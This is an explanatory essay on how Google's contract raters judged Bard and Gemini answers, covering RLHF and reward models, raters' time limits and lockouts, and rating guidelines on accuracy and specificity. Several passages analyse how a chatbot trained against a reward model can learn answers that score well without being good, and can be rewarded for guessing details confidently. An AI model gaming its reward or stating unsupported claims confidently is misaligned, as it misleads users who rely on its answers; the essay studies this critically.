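# What Google's Bard and Gemini raters said about their work, and what it implies about Gemini's style

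## How people's ratings are used to build and test a chatbot

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in the United States and the United Kingdom on 21 March 2023. Like similar chatbots, Bard ran on a large language model, a program that produces text one word at a time by estimating which words are likely to come next. On 8 February 2024 Google renamed it Gemini, after the newer family of models behind it. The Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). That October, Google gave paying subscribers its newest model (*Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app*, 2026).

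People have judged and corrected the chatbot's answers from the start. Hsiao and Collins (2023) wrote in *Try Bard and share your feedback* that Google was using "human feedback and evaluation" to improve its systems. Hsiao (2024) reported in *Bard becomes Gemini* that outside raters in blind tests had preferred the new paid version to its leading rivals. She also wrote that Google had refined the underlying model with training "based on human feedback".

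A rater is paid to judge, compare or correct a chatbot's answers. Many of Google's raters work for outside suppliers such as Appen, Accenture or GlobalLogic. Appen, an Australian company whose clients also include Salesforce and LinkedIn, employed people in 2023 to rate Google's search results and advertisements. A Google spokesperson told NPR that year that "our suppliers manage all employment terms for the raters".

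Many of these people rated Google Search results before they rated chatbot answers. Google has paid raters to assess web pages and search results since at least 2005. In January 2023, two months before Bard opened, it began having at least some of them prioritize chatbot answers over search results, according to a report by the news site Insider, summarized in Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*. For each new task, a rater saw a prompt (a question or instruction from a user) and two possible answers, and picked the better one. This sometimes took as little as a minute.

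### What becomes of a rater's work

*Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, describes how Google used such work. The method is close to the one in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), in which OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into an assistant with the help of about 40 contractors. Both methods start with a model that has been trained on a vast amount of text and can do little except continue whatever text it is given. Given a question, such a model may well follow it with more questions, or with the sort of clutter that surrounds text on a web page.

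A rater's work on a prompt, such as the invented example "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?", can be used in any of three ways.

In supervised fine-tuning, a rater may write a good answer to a prompt from scratch or correct one that the model drafted. Engineers then train the model to reproduce that answer, word by word, when given that prompt. The model learns the style of the example answers as well as their content. If the examples about medicines all end by sending the reader to a doctor, the model's answers about medicines will tend to end that way too. Google has used this effect on purpose. *Gemma* (2024), its report on a family of smaller models built with Gemini's methods, describes adding examples that encourage hedging and refusals. Scores for factual accuracy rose, and other scores did not suffer. The report credits the approach to Gemini, so at least some of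 the caution in Google's models was deliberately taught through example answers.

Or the model might produce two answers about ibuprofen and the rater might pick one, which is called a comparison. Google's engineers note that for many skills it is easier to compare answers than to write an ideal one, which helps explain why companies collect so many comparisons. Each choice affects the chatbot only indirectly, as one of many that engineers use to train a reward model. This second model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, higher for answers that people would probably prefer. The chatbot then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This last stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

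The reward model, not a person, scores the answers that the chatbot produces while it practises. In OpenAI's project, contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the practice stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. A rater's choice between answers about ibuprofen can therefore affect an answer about mortgages, if the reward model has picked up something they share, such as tone.

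Finally, the rater's judgment might serve only as a measurement, a use engineers call evaluation. Google shows raters two models' answers to the same prompt, without telling them which model wrote which, and converts each verdict to a number between -1.5 and 1.5. The average shows which model raters prefer and by how much. When Google compared an early Gemini with an older version of Bard in five languages, Gemini had a modest lead in all five, from +0.10 in German to +0.17 in Brazilian Portuguese. No model trains on the verdict about ibuprofen in this case, but people at Google decide what to build and release partly on the basis of such results.

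A rater may have no way to tell whether their choices will train a reward model or test the chatbot, because picking the better of two answers is the same task in both cases. Insider's description of the 2023 task fits either use. In OpenAI's project, the same team of contractors wrote the examples, made the comparisons and carried out the main evaluations. Google's reply to its raters' complaints, that ratings do not directly shape its models, may be true of ratings used for testing and false of ratings used for training.

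### How choices become rewards

The step from "this one is better" to a number rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Google used it for Gemma's reward model, "similarly to Gemini", as the *Gemma* report puts it. Write rA for the reward of answer A and rB for the reward of answer B. Then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding ten to both leaves it unchanged, so a reward is meaningful only relative to the reward of another answer.

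Solving for the gap gives rA − rB = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who prefer A. If raters split 50–50, the gap is ln 1 = 0, so the reward model scores the two answers equally. If 75% prefer A, the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. If 90% prefer A, it is ln 9, or about 2.2.

Training usually uses one rater's opinion on each of a great many pairs of answers, and adjusts the reward model a little after each batch. The adjustment depends on a penalty, which is higher when the model gave the rater's choice a lower probability. Suppose the model gave answer A a 90% chance of being picked over answer B. The penalty is −ln 0.9 (about 0.1) if the rater picks A, and −ln 0.1 (about 2.3) if the rater picks B. Over many pairs, the total penalty is lowest when the model predicts 90% for the kinds of answer that win 90% of the time. To collect more comparisons, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors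 rank four to nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on about 72% of the time, and those of other raters about 70% of the time. Raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the models predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater would have.

The reward model is still only a stand-in for human raters, and a chatbot that trains against it for too long can learn to give answers that score well but aren't good. OpenAI dealt with this by subtracting points when the chatbot's wording drifted too far from that of the fine-tuned model it started as. Google has raters judge the chatbot's new answers as it improves, and engineers use those ratings to update the reward model.

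In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert explains that fine-tuning works on one word after another, while RLHF works on whole answers and also teaches the model what to avoid. He regards RLHF as a general way of building subtle features of style into a model. Google sells a version of the idea to business customers, who can supply their own pairs of answers. According to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, the model learns to make preferred answers more likely and dispreferred ones less likely. The pairs don't include the rater's reason, so the record is the same whether someone chose an answer because it was correct or because it sounded authoritative.

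### How much of this still holds

The training method has changed since 2023, and people now supply less of the feedback than a simple account of RLHF would suggest. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same stages of fine-tuning, reward modeling and reinforcement learning, but Google now uses the model itself to check the quality of the data. It also puts more weight on rewards that a computer can verify, such as whether code runs, and on rewards that another model generates. Google was already building automatic raters, which are AI models that score answers in place of a person, for the first Gemini. It designed them to imitate human preferences, so those preferences can influence a chatbot indirectly.

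Human preferences still help to train Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists "human-preference data" among the material for the later stages of training, and mentions reinforcement learning from "human and critic feedback". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, also lists human-preference data. Neither document gives the amount or separates the choices of hired raters from those of ordinary users, so they don't show how much of the data comes from any one supplier's staff.

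### Confident style, hedges and calibration

An answer has a confident style if it states its claims flatly, without signs of doubt, whether or not they are true. A hedge is wording that weakens a claim or withholds a view: "may", "consult a doctor", "opinions differ". These sound like opposites, but they aren't quite. Here are three invented answers to the ibuprofen question:

- Flat: "No. Ibuprofen raises blood pressure and stops your tablets working. Take paracetamol instead."
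- Hedged about the facts: "Probably best not to. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and may weaken some kinds of tablet, though how much depends on which one you take and for how long."
- Flat about the facts, with a general disclaimer: "No. Ibuprofen raises blood pressure and stops your tablets working. Take paracetamol instead. This is general information and not medical advice. Always consult a doctor."

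The hedges in the middle answer are about particular claims, so a reader learns what is uncertain and what it depends on, and could check the name on the packet. The disclaimer in the last answer is general enough to fit advice about other health problems, and it doesn't correct the overstatement about the tablets. An answer like this is both confident and hedged, and anyone who measures hedging by counting cautious phrases will score it as careful.

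Whether a chatbot sounds too confident or not confident enough depends on calibration, the match between how sure its answers sound and how often they are right. If a chatbot sounds 90% sure in a hundred answers and about ninety are right, it is well calibrated. In Google's announcement of Bard, Hsiao and Collins warned that language models can give false information "while presenting it confidently". As an example, they showed Bard recommending the ZZ plant, a common houseplant, under a scientific name that does not exist. A chatbot can also be underconfident, adding qualifications to something simple and certain.

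In OpenAI's early work, Ouyang and colleagues found that their model sometimes gave "long hedging answers to simple questions". They also found that, when told to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, models trained on human comparisons were more inclined than plain GPT-3 to say nothing useful rather than confidently say something false. So training on people's choices doesn't automatically make a model overconfident, and a lot depends on what those people reward.

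Suppose ten raters compare the flat answer with the one that hedges about the facts. Four know enough about the drugs to choose the hedged answer, and six don't. If those six flip coins, the hedged answer wins about seven votes to three, and the formula gives it a reward about 0.85 higher. The guessing shrinks its lead, which would have been far larger if all ten had known about the drugs. But if the six all choose whichever answer sounds surer, the flat answer wins six to four and its reward is about 0.4 higher, so a taste shared by raters who don't know the facts can reverse the result.

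The same goes for disclaimers. If raters who can't judge the facts like a firm tone and also like to see a doctor mentioned, they would favour a firm answer with a disclaimer for both reasons, and reinforcement learning would push the chatbot towards such answers. Raters who followed an instruction to mark down any claim they couldn't confirm would push it away from them.

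## The Appen raters of Bard in 2023 and their time limits

The raters who complained about Bard under their own names in 2023 worked for Appen part-time from home. That March, they earned $14 to $14.50 an hour and could work at most 29 hours a week, according to NPR's *Google's ghost workers are demanding to be seen by the tech giant* (2023). At 30 hours a week, Google's standards for contractors could have entitled them to health care and sick leave. The raters who spoke to NPR said they had to stay home because of their health or their families' needs.

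The raters had been campaigning for better pay since 2022, with help from the Alphabet Workers Union, which organizes employees and contractors of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. In 2023, as chatbot answers took up more of their work, some also began to complain that they didn't have time to check whether the answers were true.

### What the raters said

Insider reported an early version of this complaint that spring, in an article on the switch to chatbot answers. According to Search Engine Land's summary, time limits ranged from 60 seconds to several minutes, and some raters said they didn't have time to research which answer was better and ended up guessing, especially on technical or complex subjects. One described the problem as "three hours of research to complete a 60-second task".

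Three hours is presumably an extreme case, but a short limit harms some ratings much more than others. A rater can see in a minute that one of two birthday poems doesn't rhyme, but can't find out in that time whether ibuprofen interferes with one kind of blood pressure tablet more than another. So the limit would leave many ratings mostly reliable, and raters would guess mainly in subjects like medicine and law, where someone without training can judge an answer by little except how it sounds.

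On 15 May 2023 Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater and union member, warned Congress in a letter that the speed at which raters had to review answers could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product, as Alba reported in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (2023), a Bloomberg article that Fortune also ran. A Senate subcommittee was about to question Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on how to regulate AI. Its chair submitted the letter for the hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

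About two weeks later, Appen fired him and five other raters. They learned on 31 May that Appen had eliminated their positions "due to business conditions". The six told Bloomberg that they had just received several emails offering bonuses for longer hours on AI work. Michelle Curtis, one of the six, said in the Alphabet Workers Union's *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023) that the company was "screaming out to hire new workers".

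On 14 June the union filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such complaints, alleging that the firings were retaliation for organizing. Nine days later, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023), Appen told all six that they would get their jobs back, with back pay. The board had not yet ruled, so nobody has officially established why Appen fired them, but the emails make "business conditions" a weak explanation. Google said the dispute was between the workers and Appen.

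In July, Alba reported on interviews with six people then working on Google's AI under contract. They said their tasks had grown in number and complexity over the previous year, and they had to assess answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without any special expertise. Bloomberg also obtained documents that set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer.

Stackhouse gave his fullest account on 13 September, when he drove from North Carolina to Washington, where the Senate was holding a forum on AI. In *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (2023), he wrote that raters often had two or three minutes for a task that takes ten minutes to verify. He had rated for Google for ten years, and the times allowed for AI tasks seemed random to him. He wrote that most raters were as accurate as they could be in the time they had.

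A company might still want short limits, because a rater finishes twenty tasks in an hour at three minutes each and only six at ten minutes each. Hurried ratings can be worthwhile because random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but mistakes in the same direction don't. If hurried raters share a preference for whichever answer sounds surer, collecting three times as many ratings would only train the reward model to favor that answer more reliably.

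### Lockouts and returned tasks

A rater who took the full ten minutes anyway risked losing paid work. According to Stackhouse, an automated system could lock the account of anyone who worked too slowly, and it stayed locked until someone dealt with the problem "days or weeks later". At $14.50 an hour and 29 hours a week, each week locked out would cost a rater about $420.

Raters were allowed to "release" a task, or return it without rating it, when the time was too short. But Stackhouse wrote that too many releases could lead to a lockout by the same system, so someone who released every task they couldn't check might lose access to the ones they could. He didn't say how many was too many, and raters may not have known, since he and others told Bloomberg that the automated grading of their work was mysterious to them. Their only direct way to tell Google that a limit was too short was a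 comments box on each task. In December 2024 Google restricted releases in a different way, by forbidding raters to skip prompts outside their expertise.

Pay also discouraged raters from releasing tasks. They had an hourly wage, but at least some of them earned it only while they had a task in front of them. Toni Allen, who rated Google's search results from her home in Oklahoma, wrote in *I'm paid $14 an hour to rate AI-generated Google search results* (2024) that waiting between tasks could take up unpaid hours of her day, and that she couldn't see how many tasks, if any, were lined up after the current one. A rater in her position who released a task would lose a few minutes of paid work and face an unpaid wait of unknown length.

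A rater for Telus, another of Google's suppliers, described something closer to payment per task in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the report of a 2025 survey by the Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity. Each task came with an estimated time, and a rater who spent ten minutes on a five-minute task was paid for five. Stackhouse didn't say whether Appen had such a rule. If it did, a rater who spent ten minutes checking a three-minute task would have earned about 73 cents, or $4.35 an hour, while one who guessed within the time limit would have kept the full hourly rate.

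So on Stackhouse's account, raters who couldn't judge an answer were usually safest judging it anyway. But guessing was also risky, because some tasks were tests. In 2017 Ars Technica reported that raters at the supplier Leapforce sometimes received "review tasks" for which Google had already settled the right answers. Raters whose answers differed too much from Google's could work only one hour a day until their scores improved, according to Boing Boing's *Google order its secretive "raters'" hours cut, so now they're going public* (2017), which quotes the report at length.

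Those raters worked on Search and other products years before Bard, but Allen wrote in 2024 that Google still determined the ratings used to grade her. A rater who picked at random would fail tests like these, but one who had become good at predicting the expected answer might pass. If whoever prepared the test had also judged mainly by how the answers read, a rater could pass without checking any facts.

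Google disputed the claim that AI was automatically flagging raters who exceeded their time targets, Alba reported. It also said that Appen was responsible for all performance reviews. Appen didn't respond to Bloomberg's questions.

Stackhouse blamed "an AI on the back end" for the lockouts, but he could see only the effects on his own account, and an ordinary timer with a cut-off could also lock people out. If so, Google could be right that no AI was flagging anyone, and Stackhouse could still be right about the lockouts. If Appen ran the reviews, it was the company best placed to explain them, but it said nothing.

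### Who set the limits

Google told Bloomberg that it "is simply not the employer of any of these workers". It said its suppliers determined their working conditions, including pay, benefits, and "hours and tasks assigned". Google didn't list time limits, though most readers would take "working conditions" to include them.

Allen, by contrast, wrote that Google assigned the limits. She logged into Google's own portal to find her tasks and followed Google's guidelines when rating. Her testimony calls for some care because she was the union's secretary and rated Search rather than Bard, although most of the results she was assessing by then were AI-generated. But NPR had also reported in 2023 that raters got their assignments directly from Google, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that suppliers determined the tasks.

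Many of the raters worked for RaterLabs, which belonged to Appen, according to *Google Contractors Get a Raise*. Engadget's *Google's 'raters' are pushing for $15 an hour* noted that RaterLabs' only known client was Google. A company with one customer could give its staff more time than that customer wants to pay for, but probably not for long.

Both sides also had legal reasons to describe the arrangement as they did. If Google controls how contractors work, the labor board may treat Google and the supplier as joint employers and require Google to bargain with the contractors' union. The union filed its charge over the six firings against Google and Appen as joint employers (NLRB, *Google LLC and Appen as Joint Employers*, 2023).

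The board had already accepted this argument for contractors on YouTube Music, and later accepted it for writers of Google's help pages, according to the Alphabet Workers Union. Google said it would appeal the YouTube Music ruling (Fortune, 2024). Neither ruling covered raters, but while such cases were in progress, Google had good reason to describe its control as slight, and the union to describe it as extensive.

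Both accounts could be partly right. Perhaps Google set a time limit for each task, as Allen wrote, and left Appen to decide what happened to raters who exceeded it. That would fit Google's remark about performance reviews and explain why raters found the system hard to understand, since they worked on Google's website but reported to Appen's managers.

Who set the time limits makes no difference to the quality of any one rating, but it does affect how long the limits were likely to last, because Appen's part in the work was nearly over. In January 2024 Google gave notice that it would end its contracts with Appen on 19 March, which affected at least two thousand workers in the United States and Canada, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024). A Google spokesperson said in Search Engine Land's *Google to cut thousands of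 search quality rater jobs* that the rating work would move to other suppliers.

If Appen had set the time limits, they should have ended with its contract, whereas limits set by Google should have moved with the tasks to other suppliers. The Telus rater was still working against a timer in 2025. This fits Allen's account only slightly better than Google's, because any supplier that sells ratings has its own reasons to hurry its raters.

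### A question from Congress

On the day of Stackhouse's statement, eight members of Congress, led by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Pramila Jayapal, wrote to Google and eight other AI companies. They asked whether each company had a process to ensure that the time allowed for a task was "sufficient from a product accuracy standpoint", and if not, why not (Office of Sen. Edward Markey, 2023). They also asked whether a human reviewed decisions to suspend workers, and whether workers flagged by an algorithm could always appeal to a person.

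These were good questions, and Google could have answered the one about time with fairly simple evidence. For example, it could have asked some raters to check a sample of answers with no time limit, recorded how long they took, and compared their choices with those of raters working under the usual limit. The members of Congress set a deadline of 11 October 2023 for a reply, but Google doesn't appear to have published one.

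The letter isn't independent support for what the raters said, because its source for the claim that workers "may have little time to assess an answer's safety" is a Twitter post by the Alphabet Workers Union.

### How far the accounts support one another

Much of the public testimony about Bard's time limits comes from one man, Stackhouse. He wrote the letter to the Senate and the September statement, and he spoke to Bloomberg and the news site Verdict. He told Verdict about "tight time restraints" and the threat of punishment for unfinished work. He gave his account under his own name and stood by it after losing his job and getting it back, so there is little reason to doubt that he believed it. But he was also campaigning for better pay, and a warning that underpaid raters would produce a dangerous chatbot was useful to that campaign.

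He isn't the only source for the claim that some limits were very short. Insider's raters described limits of a minute and upward, and the shortest deadline in the documents Bloomberg obtained was three minutes, though no average has been published. Some of the anonymous raters may have been union members too, but that wouldn't change what was in the documents. The people Bloomberg interviewed didn't know which system had produced the answers they were rating, and the instructions Insider described didn't mention Bard by name. The link to Bard is very likely right, given the dates and Google's replies, but for some of these tasks it is an inference.

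How much time the work needed is less certain. The ten-minute figure is Stackhouse's own. Allen agreed that a few minutes were less than it took "to do the job right", but she was describing search results. Under Google's guidelines, Bard's raters needed to do only a quick check when they judged how helpful an answer was, so Google could argue that three minutes was enough for the task it had set. That argument has some force as a reply to a complaint about working conditions, but it would be less reassuring to someone relying on Bard for the dose of a medicine.

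The lockouts have the least support, since Stackhouse is the only Bard rater who described them in any detail. The 2017 report on Leapforce confirms that a supplier had cut raters' access to work before, but for inaccurate ratings, not slow ones.

The 2025 survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity covered 160 data workers in the United States, 31% of whom had been suspended, mostly without pay. Of those whose jobs came with estimated times, more than half thought the times were often too short to complete a task accurately. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped or escalated a task for this reason, and a third did so frequently every week. So the threat of a lockout, where there was one, didn't stop people from handing tasks back.

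But the union helped run that survey and recruited people through social media and networks of workers, which probably attracted those with complaints. The respondents worked for 28 suppliers, and some did not work on Google's products. The figures are therefore better evidence that such conditions were common in this kind of work than that Appen imposed them on Bard's raters two years earlier.

One account of Appen came from outside the union's campaign. Cyrus Shepard, a consultant who helps websites rank higher on Google, took a job there as a search rater to see what he could learn. In *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)*, he found the work challenging, praised the training, and didn't complain about time limits. The lack of complaint is weaker evidence because he had signed a strict confidentiality agreement, which allowed him to discuss only what was common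 knowledge in his industry or came from his own skills and experience.

Shepard also wrote that raters don't get to see how Google uses their ratings. The contractors who spoke to Alba likewise didn't know where their feedback on AI answers went.

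## The instructions given in 2023 to those who rated and wrote Bard's answers

Raters didn't know what became of their ratings, but Google had given them complicated written instructions for rating answers. Alba obtained some of these instructions and quoted parts of them in the July 2023 article. Google also asked its own employees to rewrite some of Bard's answers in February 2023, and workers at the supplier Accenture wrote answers from scratch that year.

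The published instructions contained no rule to reward or write confident answers. If they made Bard sound surer than it should have, it was through other rules, such as those on how much detail an answer should contain and how thoroughly raters should check it.

### How raters judged helpfulness

Google's guidelines had six points for deciding whether an answer was helpful, including its specificity, the freshness of its information and its coherence. Raters also had to make sure answers contained nothing harmful, offensive or overly sexual, and no "inaccurate, deceptive, or misleading information".

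The rule against inaccuracy was less strict than it sounds, because Google told raters to look for misleading content using "your current knowledge or quick web search". They did not need to carry out "a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. In effect, raters would mark answers down only for errors they recognized or could find quickly.

Some errors are much easier to notice than others. Alba described a prompt asking for the best words someone could make with the letters K, E, G, A, O, G and W. The model listed "wagon", then "WOKE" 42 times. Those letters do spell "woke", but they can't spell "wagon" because there is no N. A hurried rater would notice the repetition but could easily overlook the missing N, because "wagon" looks like the one sensible suggestion on the list. Mistakes about drugs or state laws often look sensible too.

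Google still had a good reason to reward specificity. When Bard launched, it ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA, an earlier Google model built for conversation, according to a company statement that Search Engine Roundtable quoted. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) explained in *LaMDA* that a model can do well by being dull if raters judge only whether its replies make sense. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% for sensibleness, better than some large chatbots.

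The LaMDA team also had raters score specificity. If a user says "I love Eurovision", the reply "Me too" scores 0 because it would fit many other conversations, while "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" scores 1. If Bard's raters used the word in a similar sense, they would have marked down answers that withheld everything useful. They would also have had no reason to credit "consult a doctor", which fits nearly any question about health.

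A specific answer can still be false. LaMDA's raters counted a reply as sensible if it fitted the conversation and didn't contradict anything said earlier. By those standards, "Ibuprofen stops your blood pressure tablets working" is sensible and specific, even though it overstates the problem.

Raters judging freshness could also mark down an answer for an honest warning about its age. Freshness is relevant to some tasks, such as one in which an Appen worker had to compare two answers about the latest news on Florida's ban on gender-affirming care. But another rater saw a long answer that began "As of my knowledge cutoff in September 2021", a phrase associated with OpenAI's GPT-4. (Google said it had not trained Bard on data from ChatGPT.) Readers learn from that opening how old the information is, but a rater may mark the answer down as stale because of it. An equally old answer without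 the warning might look current to anyone who didn't check.

Google had used a stricter definition of helpfulness before. In experiments with LaMDA, a reply counted as helpful only if the user found it useful and had independently confirmed with a search tool that its information was correct. That was a research project, and holding every answer from a general chatbot to the same standard would have been expensive.

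OpenAI made a similar compromise. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes training a model to answer questions by browsing the web, explains that contractors didn't have to research factual accuracy independently because this "would have been difficult and subjective". But WebGPT's answers came with passages from the pages the model had visited, so contractors could compare the claims with those, while a Bard rater who relied on "current knowledge" might have had no source to compare them with.

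### The wrong date for "Moonwalker"

Google's guidelines included a sample answer to the question "Who is Michael Jackson?" that dated the release of his film "Moonwalker" to 1983, five years too early. Google told raters that this was "verifiably incorrect" but "minor in the context of answering the question".

That is a reasonable way to judge a single answer. Someone who asks who Michael Jackson is mainly needs to learn that he was a famous singer, and an answer that explains this well but gets a film's date wrong is better than a vague one. The same mistake would ruin an answer to "When did 'Moonwalker' come out?" Raters could also lower a score slightly for a minor error, since Google told Alba that they used a sliding scale to make their feedback more precise.

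Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute and a former AI ethicist at Google, told Alba that it was troubling for a chatbot to get "main facts" wrong. She said the guidance could worsen the tendency of such tools to "look like they're giving details that are correct, but are not".

Calling the date of "Moonwalker" a main fact about Michael Jackson is a stretch. Hanna's other point is stronger, because small errors add up. If an answer contains ten details and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is wrong. A precise year also makes an answer sound well researched. "In the 1980s" would have been true, but a rater who rewards specificity and forgives the wrong date would prefer "in 1983".

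A simple calculation shows how the rules on specificity, checking and minor errors work together. Suppose a chatbot isn't sure of a date and can either guess or leave it out. Let s be the amount a date adds to the answer's score if the rater sees nothing wrong with it, and c the amount the answer loses if the rater catches a mistake. If q is the chance that the date is wrong and the rater notices, then guessing changes the score, on average, by:

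(1 − q)s − qc

This is positive whenever q is less than s / (s + c). If a caught mistake lowers the rating three times as much as a date raises it, guessing raises the expected rating as long as fewer than a quarter of the guesses are both wrong and caught. Suppose half the chatbot's guesses are wrong. If raters checked every date, q would be one half and guessing would lower the expected rating. If they check one date in three, q falls to one sixth and guessing raises it. If raters don't penalize wrong dates, c is zero and guessing raises the expected rating unless every guess is wrong and every rater notices.

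Chatbots don't do this calculation, but training on such scores would push them towards the same behavior. The numbers are invented, and Google hasn't published the real ones. Still, each of the three rules makes guessing more attractive, and together they could reward a chatbot for stating details without good grounds.

### Google's reply about tone

Google told Alba that some workers who were worried about accuracy may have been rating answers to train the model on tone, presentation or other qualities the company tests, rather than on accuracy.

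This is plausible, because Google had separated such qualities before. To choose between several possible replies, LaMDA first threw out any that seemed unsafe and then ranked the rest by a score that engineers had built from raters' judgments:

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Each P is the model's estimate of the probability that raters would describe the reply that way. The formula has no term for truth, which Thoppilan and colleagues handled separately by training the model to look up its claims and revise its draft. People who rated replies for interestingness didn't need to check the facts, so it would have been unfair to blame them for LaMDA's mistakes.

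But the reply doesn't fit all of the instructions. Under the guidelines that Alba quoted, raters judging helpfulness had to consider, though not rigorously, whether an answer was inaccurate. Alba had also reported that workers were often asked whether answers contained verifiable evidence, which goes beyond presentation.

The reply is also less reassuring about confidence than about accuracy. Someone who rates only tone may well prefer an answer that sounds confident, and has no reason to check whether the confidence is justified. Google would have to rely on its separate accuracy ratings to correct for this. A false answer in a firm tone might get high marks for tone and low marks for accuracy, and whether training encouraged it would depend on how much weight Google gave to each.

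### Checking answers against evidence

Another kind of rating task could have provided such a correction. Raters received a user's question, the chatbot's response, and a few AI-generated "target sentences" with their sources, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Google warned them that answers might often "misrepresent the information" or add something that wasn't in the evidence.

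Suppose the source is a leaflet that reads "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure in some people." The sentence "Ibuprofen raises blood pressure" misrepresents the leaflet, because it drops "can" and "in some people". A sentence that keeps those words but adds "usually within a week" goes beyond it. A rater can spot either problem without medical training.

Raters who did this task strictly would mark down overconfident answers, because a sentence that is more certain than its source misrepresents it. The published excerpts don't show how strict Google wanted raters to be. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) describes a demanding version of the task, although Bard's raters didn't use that document. Annotators first read the model's text without the source, to make sure it is clear enough to judge. They then see the source and decide whether everything in the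 text follows from it. If the wording is misleading, leaves out important context or changes even a slight detail, the text is "not fully attributable". By this standard, an answer that dates "Moonwalker" to 1983 would fail if its source gave 1988, even if the date mattered little to the user's question.

The way a company scores these checks can also favor answers that admit ignorance. Thoppilan and colleagues measured groundedness as the percentage of answers with supported claims among those that made claims about the world, and informativeness as the percentage among all answers.

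If a chatbot gives 100 answers, 60 of which make claims, and sources support 45 of those 60, its groundedness is 45/60, or 75%, and its informativeness is 45%. If it had said "I don't know" in place of ten of the 15 unsupported answers, its groundedness would have risen to 45/50, or 90%, and its informativeness would have stayed the same. If it had replaced ten supported answers that way, both scores would have fallen, to 70% and 35%. So a chatbot does best on these two measures if it says "I don't know" only when sources don't support the answer it would have given. A rater who judges helpfulness alone would probably give "I don't know" a low mark in both cases.

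Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that a claim can match its source perfectly and still be false, because the source may be wrong. But raters could check for a match even on subjects they knew nothing about, if they had time to read the source.

The guidelines included an example about lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. The two published descriptions of it differ. Alba wrote that it concerned evidence a rater could use to determine the right dose. Popular Science wrote that it asked contractors to judge how helpful and true Bard's own dosage recommendations were. Alba's version is probably closer to the document, because Popular Science was summarizing Alba's original report.

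If so, the example is less alarming than it first seems, because a rater with a reliable source could compare the dose in the answer with the dose on the page. Noticing what the answer has left out is harder. Suppose the source gives one starting dose for most adults and a lower one for people who already take certain other drugs. If the answer gives only the usual dose, the number matches the source, and a rater with three minutes might approve it even though it omits the exception, a hedge that a patient would need.

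Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, asked Alba why a machine that gives the weather forecast in Florida should also be able to advise people on medication doses. Google had asked its own employees for help earlier that year and told them to mark such advice down.

### What Google asked its own employees to do

In mid-February 2023, about a month before Bard opened to the public, Google asked its own employees, rather than contractors from Appen or Accenture, to help improve it. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, wanted two to four hours of their time. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who oversaw Search, emailed a list of dos and don'ts for fixing Bard's responses, according to Goodwin's *Googlers urged to help improve Bard, its AI chatbot*. CNBC had viewed the email, according to Breen's *Google Employees Have to Fix Bard's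 Bad Responses After 'Botched' Rollout*.

9to5Google's *Google asking employees to help train Bard by rewriting wrong answers* reports that Google asked employees to "thoughtfully" rewrite incorrect answers on topics they "understand well". Google explained that "Bard learns best by example", and Raghavan told employees that their work would "help accelerate the model's training". This sounds like supervised fine-tuning, though none of the reports described the method.

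Unlike Google's employees, the contract raters who spoke to Alba could not stick to topics they knew. An employee who had never heard of lisinopril could rewrite an answer about something else. Employees who took part could also earn a badge for their internal profiles. The ten most active people in Raghavan's organization would get to share their feedback with him directly, while the contractors could give feedback only through their comments box.

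Google had also used rewriting to improve LaMDA. Workers used a search tool to research the claims in its replies, then rewrote the replies to include what they found, with links to the sources. Thoppilan and colleagues gave an example of what the model learned from this. A user asked LaMDA about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and it wrote in its first draft that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. This was very unlikely, since Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. After two searches, the model dropped the claim and wrote instead that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture.

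The new version was better because it had a source, but it replaced one flat claim with another. A good rewrite should do that when a correct answer is easy to find. A model will learn from rewrites to express doubt only if some of them cover questions that remain uncertain after a search, and if the rewriter explains the uncertainty.

### A neutral tone without opinions

Google also told employees that the rewritten answers had to be "polite, casual and approachable", in the first person, with an "unopinionated, neutral tone". Employees were not to describe Bard as a person, imply that it had emotions or claim that it had human-like experiences. Google also told them not to make assumptions about people based on characteristics such as race, religion or political ideology.

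The ban on emotion was a change from LaMDA, whose revised answer about Gascoigne began "Oh wow, her life course is so inspiring." 9to5Google observed that Google seemed to want to avoid replies like those of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which was behaving erratically that same week.

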